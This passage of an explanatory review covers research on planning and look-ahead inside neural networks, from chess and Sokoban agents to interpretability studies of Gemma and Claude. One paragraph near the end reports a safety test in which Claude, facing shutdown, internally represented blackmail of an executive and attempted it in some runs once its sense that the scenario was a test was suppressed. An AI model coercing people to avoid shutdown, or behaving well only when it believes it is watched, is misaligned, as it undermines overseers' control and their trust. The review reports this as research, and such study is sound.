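If a feature meets the first criterion but matters only immediately before the model writes the token, it counts as improvisation. The researchers label a case "can't say" if the token is already in the prompt or the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

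The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on 60 basic Python problems that its instruction-tuned version solves. Their procedure found planning on 13 problems and improvisation on 11, and gave neither label to the other 36. In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Features for "1", which tells Python to use the second item, were already active when the model was about to write the comma before it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. Gemma did not meet the criteria for planning at any point in a rhyming couplet for which other researchers had reported planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

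The base version of Gemma, without instruction training, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. Nainani and colleagues take this to mean that instruction training improves a planning ability the base model already has. But the planning problems may just be harder, and the sample is small.

One of their examples shows a weakness in the criteria. When the model was about to write the formula for the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, suppressing features for "2" made it write a wrong recursive program. The procedure traced the plan back to the network's first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the words that name the problem, so that feature can't encode a plan to write this formula.

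In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as fully planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write both that word and a context that suits it. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. They wouldn't count this as full planning unless the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was. In their test case, "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "a" or "an" before the noun, and it can choose "an" reliably only if it already represents "accountant". Nainani and colleagues are less strict, since they require the words before the target to change but not to fit it.

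Neither set of criteria tests for search, because a model could meet either one with a single target chosen by a heuristic. The base version of Gemma came closest to representing alternatives, with features for both "2" and an incorrect "-" on the tetrahedral problem. Suppressing the "-" features gave the right formula. The two targets competed, but the experiment doesn't show that the model evaluated either one. Hanna and Ameisen also found that planning for "a" or "an" uses different mechanisms from rhyming, so the Alibaba Qwen-3 models they studied don't seem to have one general planning procedure.

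### How the tests go wrong

A probe can often predict later words from a hidden state, and several studies have treated this as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the numbers to come, but the model needs no plan to continue the sequence. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that is compatible with a plan from a place in the network where the plan forms, and reports that a model can have strong information of this kind without having such a place.

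Another check, which Millière and Buckner illustrate with grammar, uses the model's mistakes. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, a probe for the subject's number should read "plural", and changing the hidden state to "singular" should correct the verb. If the probe reads "singular" instead, the model was probably using something else to choose the verb.

Interventions can change a model's output for uninteresting reasons. The feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly because their vectors point in similar directions. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through later features that promote "a" or "an". They also found that removing random features occasionally made the model worse, but boosting them never made it better, so an edit that improves the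 answer is better evidence than one that damages it.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) shows that the position where an edit works can be misleading evidence of where a model makes a decision. In small open models completing rhymes, adding a feature for a new rhyming word had an effect at only one position, almost always the last one before the word. Random features also had their largest effect at that position in 25 of 30 trials, so part of the result reflects where any edit has the most effect, rather than where the model decides on the rhyme. The size of the effect was more informative. In the two setups where the new word became likely, the real features raised its probability to 0.48 and 0.85, while no random feature raised its own favoured word above 0.003.

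A large ratio can also be misleading when the starting probability is tiny. In another of Jacopin's setups, the edit made the target word 157 times as likely, but this raised its probability only from about 3 in 100 million to 4.5 in a million, which would almost never change the text. Jacopin looked for features that promote rhyming words, so he could have missed a plan stored in some other form. He says that his tests did not recover planning, but he does not claim that they refuted it.

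### When the difference is only a level of description

Some disagreements about whether a system uses heuristics or an algorithm can't be settled by any test. Levesque's pamphlet is a set of simple rules for looking up digit sums and writing down digits, and it is also the school method of addition. Both descriptions are correct and predict the same answer to every question, so nothing about the pamphlet favors one over the other. Someone who calls a network's arithmetic a bag of heuristics and someone who calls it an algorithm may also be giving two correct descriptions of the same procedure.

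Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a model only predicts tokens, and so can't reason, because it was trained to predict them. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that a network can't search because each of its neurons applies a simple rule.

Other disagreements are about what the network would do, and tests can settle those. Levesque's two books are both lists of instructions, but only the one with procedures could exist. A bag of heuristics in the strict sense and a search built from heuristics should also differ, in how they respond to the same edits. A model is searching if it represents both 6 and 3 as targets, scores each by whether the remaining numbers can make it, and switches targets when researchers edit a score.

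## Look-ahead in networks that play games

Board games and puzzles are useful for finding search inside a network because programs that search them well already exist. A chess engine can find the best move in a position and the moves that should follow, so researchers know which future moves a network should represent if it looks ahead. They can also measure how much weaker a network plays without a search program.

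### Chess without a search program

The strongest chess engines combine a neural network with a search program. Leela Chess Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, in which the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program spends more of its time on the lines that look best. Stockfish uses a small, fast network to score the positions its search reaches.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a transformer could play chess if it learned from Stockfish's judgements but had no tree search of its own. They ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games. This computation, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years, produced 15.3 billion scored moves. They then trained transformers to predict the scores, the largest with 16 layers and 270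 million weights. To choose a move, a short program runs the transformer once for each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest predicted score.

That short program does search, but only one move ahead. It never examines the opponent's reply, so the network can account for later moves only within a single forward pass.

Elo ratings measure playing strength. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player should win this share of the points:

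1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The largest transformer earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs and tested them on 10,000 chess puzzles.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's network alone, choosing a move directly | 2292 | 88.6% |
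| Transformer with 270 million weights | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero with tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela with tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100% |

The transformer can't have reached this result by memorisation, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. But it is rated 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that it learned from, so Stockfish should score about 91% in games between them. Tree search makes an even larger difference for Leela, adding 566 Elo points, which corresponds to a score of about 96% against the network alone.

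The rating against people also reflects a little help from Stockfish. Training scored every forced win as 100%, and the transformer has no record of its earlier moves, so in a won position it could keep switching between winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

The number of layers also affected performance. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller transformers with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. Those with 2 and 4 layers solved 55% and 41% of puzzles, those with 8 and 16 solved 80% and 81%, and one with 32 did no better. They suggest that extra layers might let a network carry out more search steps, but extra layers would also allow more elaborate heuristics.

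### The exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training it takes to replace search. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a network plays against itself, using tree search to find stronger moves, and then trains on the games.

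On the 9×9 board, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. He found that each tenfold increase in training compute made up for a reduction of about 15-fold in the compute used during play. For a network of fixed size, reducing the search by a factor of s therefore requires multiplying the training by about

s^(log 10 ÷ log 15) ≈ s^0.85

Suppose a player examines 512 positions per move. With 10 times the training, it could play equally well by examining about 34, and with 100 times the training, 2 or 3. With about 200 times the training it would need only the position in front of it, and the search would be gone. (Jones also varied the size of the networks, and a larger network uses more compute per position, so the real numbers of positions would differ.)

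Whether this trade saves compute overall depends on how many moves the network plays. If the original training used as much compute as a million moves of search, ten times the training adds the equivalent of nine million moves, and saving 14/15 of the search on each move makes up for this after about 9.6 million moves. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute during play than in training. He explains the difference between the two by saying that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

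The rate at which training compute trades off against search may not hold in bigger games. Jones found that the training compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar growth of playing strength with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but does not cover the trade-off with search.

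Neither study examined the networks' internal computations. A network that plays well without a search program could be relying on learned heuristics instead of search, or it could have learned to run a search within its layers.

### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines Leela's network without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it gives a probability to every legal move in one forward pass. Each of the 64 squares has its own hidden state, as each token does in a language model, so researchers can look for information about a future move in the hidden states of the squares involved.

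The researchers didn't expect Leela to look ahead in every position, so they selected positions where simple rules were unlikely to be enough. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. (A "move" here is one player's turn.) They kept a puzzle only if a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%, Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, and the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. The last condition was needed because a later move is hard to predict if the opponent has several plausible replies. About 22,500 puzzles were left. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook checkmates on h4.

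The researchers then used activation patching. They altered each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece, choosing changes that ruined the winning move for Leela but made little difference to the weak network. They copied hidden states from the altered version into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. They also patched the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. The most influential of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would cut 50% to 37%.

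A single attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Zeroing the one attention weight that carries this information, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

They also found 78 heads that attend along the lines on which a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles with more than three moves, they picked the heads for the type of piece that would land on the third move's square and blocked only those heads from reading that square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. This is the best evidence that the network works out what the piece would do from its new square, because a memorised link between two squares wouldn't need that information.

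Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the first move. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, and 15% of the time on an untrained copy of the network.

These results are strong evidence of look-ahead, but only on a selected set of puzzles. Leela had solved all of them, and in 83% the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares lines, which search requires.

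In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested this on 609 puzzles in which Leela was roughly evenly split between two good first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so information about where both lines lead affects the choice. But two separate pattern detectors could produce the same effect, just as separate rules could promote 6 and 3 as targets in the puzzle about making 24. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. He also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though probes read them much less accurately than nearer moves. He puts the network's limit at about that distance.

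### Finding the right move and playing another

A working search inside a network does not always decide what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found many positions where Leela's look-ahead worked but the network still played the wrong move.

They read off the move that Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, a middle or late layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved and 8,648 that it forgot. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, where looking ahead to the solver's second move should be enough.

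The earlier tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict where that move would land with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the single attention link in layer 12 reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead supported that move even though the network preferred another.

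Of the forgotten solutions, 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to learned preferences for safe play, which grow stronger in the late layers. To test this, they shifted the hidden states near the end of the network in a direction that puts less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before. Shifts in random directions had much less effect.

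The steering result is slightly less direct evidence of look-ahead than it looks, because the change does more than uncover solutions that look-ahead had already found. On the separate set, it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. It makes the network more aggressive in general, which suits puzzles because the winning move is so often a sacrifice. Look-ahead also wasn't the only support for the forgotten moves. Among puzzles where the network showed signs of look-ahead and ranked the right move first just before the last layer, cutting the attention link displaced that move in only 30%.

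The training goal doesn't seem to be the problem. Leela's network learns to match the moves that tree search explores most, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. If such positions had come up often in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. The cautious heuristics presumably come from ordinary games, where they usually help.

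Leela's last layer discards many correct sacrifices, but it raises the network's tournament rating from 1670 to 2268. The result of look-ahead is added to the contributions of many heuristics, which can outweigh it. Researchers therefore can't infer from a wrong answer that a network failed to look ahead, or predict its answers just from having found a look-ahead mechanism.

### Plans that form and change in Sokoban

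Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid onto target squares. Pushing a box into the wrong place can make a level impossible, so greedy play often fails. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play it by trial and error in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, with rewards for getting boxes onto targets and no simulator for trying out moves. Their main network is recurrent, meaning that it reuses the same layers. It runs three layers three times before each move and keeps its hidden state for the next move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels.

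Guez and colleagues made trained networks take no action for up to 10 steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change during these steps, so they only gave the network more time to compute, with each step adding nine passes through a layer. Performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. Extra computation should help a search, but it should also help any long calculation that involves no choices.

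*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measured the benefit of idle steps throughout the training of a similar network. The gain from eight idle steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. The decline on medium levels may be due to amortisation, since a network that has learned to solve those levels quickly gains less from waiting.

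Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They used small probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would step onto it again and from which side, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Probes that read only the hidden state at that square did far better than probes that read the board. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

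The researchers also watched the arrows change while the network ran. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, which resembles bidirectional search. In one example, the network replaced a box's short route with a longer one after the short route turned out to be blocked. In another, it switched a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues report that editing these plans steers the player, and that the plans emerge in training along with the ability to use extra computation.

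The examples of revision are illustrations, so they don't show how often the network rejects a route. But replacing a failed candidate with another is closer to the working definition of search than anything found in Leela. There, both lines are present at once, and it is unclear how the network evaluates them.

### What carries over to language models

The chess and Sokoban results show that a network can learn to look ahead without being designed to. Jenner and colleagues say their chess results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models, and the differences are large. The chess networks learned one game from huge numbers of positions that a search program had already analysed, while language models learn from text, most of which records what people wrote but not the options they rejected. Leela also receives the whole board as input, but a language model has to build its own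 picture of a situation from words, as Othello-GPT did from a list of moves. A mistake in that picture would spoil any look-ahead based on it. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, now several years old, solved 66.5% of the puzzles from the written record of the game.

The Sokoban network's extra thinking time has no direct counterpart within one forward pass of an ordinary language model, though a looped transformer would come closer. The trade-off Jones measured between training compute and search compute is even less likely to transfer. He trained and tested his networks on the same game, whereas a language model can be asked almost anything, and its training covers some kinds of question much less than others.

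The override in Leela is the most likely to have a parallel in language models, because they also add up the contributions of many components. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a language model's middle layers contained the right answer and its late layers replaced it, either because the prompt included false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user. They leave open whether the same thing happens to solutions a model has worked out step by step, as in mathematics.

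## Intermediate steps and advance plans inside language models

Language models are trained to predict the next token, but doing that well may require them to work out more than the next token. Researchers look for signs that a model has worked out the unstated fact that links a question to its answer, or has chosen the word that will end a line before it gets there.

### Two facts in one forward pass

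To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that he married Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity. The model might also answer without recalling Lennon, because "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear together in text.

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested the two steps separately, with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. The first test checked whether describing Wonder indirectly in the prompt increased the model's internal recall of him. The second checked whether increasing that recall made the model draw more on what it knows about him. For some kinds of fact, the evidence for both steps was strong, and models used the whole route on more than 80% of prompts. On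 average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Evidence for that step also grew with model size, but evidence for the second did not.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for the weak second step. They built 82,020 two-hop questions and dropped any that a model still got right when either the song title or the word "performer" was removed. They tested six open models with 32 to 80 layers. For each model, they compared questions it got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

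To read a hidden state, researchers inserted it into a second prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, in place of the final name in the list. The model then described whatever the state represented. If it described John Lennon, the state contained the bridge entity.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at the song title, around layer 9 on average for questions the model got right and layer 12 for those it got wrong. The answer appeared later, at the last position, around layers 14 and 17 respectively. In between, information about the bridge moved to the last position, mostly in the middle layers. The second lookup therefore has to use facts stored in the later layers, and a late bridge leaves fewer layers for it. The evidence linking a late bridge to wrong answers is mixed, because the bridge came later on wrong answers in only four of the six models. The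 method also found the bridge in only 46–75% of right answers, so the models may have used other routes on some of the rest.

Biran and colleagues tested the explanation by copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, then letting the model continue, so that the earlier layers, which do store the needed facts, could process it. This fixed 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. At the last position of the one model they show in detail, it worked best when the state moved from high layers to low ones, as the explanation predicts. But they counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some of the fixes may have come from disturbing a model that was already close to the right answer.

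### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the same two steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the tracing method that showed how it adds 36 and 59. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In their map of the computation, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features that make the model name a capital to promote "Austin".

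The map describes an imitation of the model, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something else. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

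Claude also uses a heuristic, a shortcut that connects Dallas to Austin without going through Texas. On this question, it gives the same answer as the two-step route. The Sacramento result shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much each route normally contributes. The researchers had pushed the Texas features below zero, and for some replacements that weren't US states, they needed a stronger push to change the answer.

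A model that computes intermediate results also has to avoid giving them as the final answer. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", Claude activates features for 4 + 5 that promote the answer 9. When other features detect that the expression continues, the 4 + 5 features also supply 9 to the multiplication, and the model writes 27. One component can therefore serve several calculations, like a subroutine in a program.

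Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published come from the successes. These cases show that Claude can do two-step reasoning in one forward pass, but not how often it does.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the first word of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme.

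Those features influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. "Rabbit" promoted "like", which leads towards a comparison. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude chose a transition that suited "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

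This is good evidence of look-ahead because the target word changes how the whole line is built. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. Nainani and colleagues found no such plan when they tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on a rhyming couplet.

### Preparation and overlap

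It is less clear why a model would learn to do this. During ordinary training, an error in predicting one token adjusts the computation at that position and at the earlier positions it reads from. Training can therefore favor computing information at earlier positions that only later ones need. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. Under their alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, each position computes only what helps with its own prediction, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

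To separate the two, they trained models without the signal that runs from later errors back to earlier positions. This method, which they call myopic training, prevents a model from learning to prepare deliberately. They first used a task that rewards preparation. A two-layer model reads random numbers and must output either the current number or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. It does best if it computes sin(10x) for each number as it arrives, and a model with ordinary training learned to do this. When the sum was due 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

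The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 from scratch in three ways. Lower loss means better prediction.

| Training | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model gave the right token about 11% less probability on average, so deliberate preparation helps a little, but most of the benefit of earlier text comes without it. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights and found that larger models gained more from preparation. They took models that had already had ordinary training and trained them further with either the ordinary or the myopic method, using passages of only 64 tokens, which are too short to reveal much long-range preparation.

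The small difference isn't evidence against planning in poems. When "green" replaced Claude's own target, the first word of the line changed from "Illuminating" to "Upon". The planned word therefore helps predict the next token, and a model could learn to choose it early for that reason alone. Such planning would fit the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

### Words that a model is ready to say

The studies described so far looked for particular facts or words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a more general method, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers worked at Anthropic and mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

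Suppose researchers slightly change the hidden state h at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden state at that position and at later positions t′. For each layer, the lens averages this effect:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) ÷ ∂h_ℓ(t)

The average runs over positions and over 1,000 texts, so J_ℓ captures what a state usually leads the model to say, rather than what it leads to in one context. The lens then turns a hidden state into word scores with the model's own output matrix U:

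scores = U × normalise(J_ℓ × h_ℓ)

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. The Jacobian lens corrects for what later layers usually do, which makes earlier layers easier to read.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the states that can be formed by combining a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in hidden states. In Sonnet 4.5, it has readable content from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the layers, after which the lens mostly shows the next token.

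The lens can reveal computation unrelated to the next token. In one test, Claude was asked to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The intermediate results 21 and 42, then the answer 49, reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers, and activation patching confirmed the order.

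### Swapping a spider for an ant

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how far the hidden state pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. Claude then answered 6.

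Across 50 such questions, a similar swap put the matching new answer first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap might have inserted the answer directly if the "spider" direction contained a trace of "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, so Claude was using that word before it had the answer.

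The researchers then represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the concept. The J-space part accounted for 10–15% of this representation's variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed the answer on 28% of prompts, and on 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space.

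A rhyme gave a similar result. After "The soldier marched into the night", Claude planned "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in the hidden states changed the ending to "morning light". The edit changed both the planned word and the word before it, which is close to Hanna and Ameisen's standard for full planning, although this is a single example.

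The same edit can also change the answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the standard swap worked 76 times and a double-strength swap 101 times. Swaps worked best for concepts that the lens had shown clearly beforehand. In a strict bag of heuristics, each rule adds directly to the answer, so a shared representation used by several later computations doesn't fit that description. Heuristics could still produce and use the shared representation.

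### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every position across a range of layers to see what depends on the J-space. They kept the directions for words the model was about to output, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning and not its output.

| Little change, even with heavy removal | Drops well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
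|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-hop questions |
| Judging sentiment or grammar | Decoding a shift cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia, translation, summaries and sonnets |

Heavy removal cut accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero, but the model could still write fluently. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because the text held intermediate results that would otherwise have had to stay in the hidden states.

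A model can rely on information in its J-space for one task but not for another that uses the same information. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. In a second test, Claude broke lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared, and editing them changed the answer.

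Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space serves flexible reasoning, while practised tasks bypass it. Their examples show this pattern clearly, but the boundary between the two kinds of task is unclear. They count one-step factual recall among the tasks that survive without the J-space, yet performance on trivia drops. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space, which would make part of their conclusion true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

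### Outside responses

The word "workspace" comes from a theory that information becomes conscious when a shared system makes it available to many specialised processes in the brain. Anthropic invited outside comments on its report and introduces them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the commentators, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, helped develop the version of the theory that inspired Anthropic's work. They wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, while the company was revising its report partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is closer to peer review than to independent replication.

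*J-Space*, an explainer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model. It concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this either.

The lens's limitations matter more for the question of search. It can name only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also gives an unordered list, so seeing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't reveal how the model relates them, and a plan consists largely of such relations. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. A failed swap could mean that the model wasn't using the concept or that the lens had the wrong direction for it.

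### How much of this is search

The model answers the questions about Dallas and the spider through a chain of lookups, each returning one result. It doesn't compare alternatives, so this is serial computation without search.

The rhyming examples come closer to search. Claude had at least two candidates at the line break, "rabbit" and "habit", and used the second when the researchers suppressed the first. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as considering several possibilities in advance. But both words can be active just because they rhyme with "grab it", and the one with more support would then be chosen, as "France" is over "Belgium" in factual recall. A search would also evaluate each candidate. The injection experiments give some reason to doubt that Claude does this, because when "green" was injected, Claude wrote a line leading to it even though it doesn't rhyme with "light". Still,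 a strong injection could have overridden a check that normally works.

Gurnee and colleagues report other cases in which one option wins, but they don't show the model comparing the options. In one test, Claude saw a history of choices between A and B, learned whether the last one had made it happy or sad, and had to repeat that choice or switch. The lens clearly showed only the strategy that suited the outcome. In another, the researchers gave it a blend of two country names. Early layers reflected the blend in proportion, but from about 38% of the way through, the hidden state settled on one country. Here the model selected between two readings of a word, with no goal involved.

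The J-space may also be too small for a wide search. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any one position, and only one or two in any layer. Many more words could be present when they were related. A model that kept its candidates in the J-space could therefore compare only a few unrelated options at a time, though it might keep others elsewhere.

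The best sign that a model considered an option and rejected it comes from a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before it wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and part of "blackmail", but Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed words such as "fake" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13, so its judgement that the situation was a test had influenced its choice. But the same edit also reduced how often it wrote down that judgement, from 71% of runs to 3%, so Claude may have done some of the evaluation in its written reasoning.

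A direct test for search would need candidate words that simple rules can't separate. Researchers could ask a model for a second line of exactly four words with a fixed opening, chosen so that two words both rhyme and suit the topic but only one can end a sensible line. Rules for sound and topic would support both words about equally, while a model that works through the possible lines should favour the one that fits.

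## How much models can work out before writing anything

Researchers could trace the answers about Dallas and the spider because those questions are simple. For harder questions, they use the cruder method of making a model answer with no chain of thought (no-CoT) and seeing how difficult the questions can get before it fails. This measures how much a model can work out in its hidden layers, but not how.

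### Turning accuracy into minutes

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, describes a study called *Think Fast* (June 2026) that tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. The testers prompted the models to answer immediately and limited the output format to leave no room for reasoning. Recent models can also reason in text that users don't see, so testers check that the developer's system reports zero reasoning tokens for each reply. The main results cover only questions with short answers, because a model that writes a long program can work through the problem in its comments.

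The researchers gave each question a length, which is the average time a person needs to solve it with a calculator, pencil and paper. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

where P(t) is the model's chance of answering a question that takes a person time t, and s sets how fast that chance falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's no-CoT time horizon.

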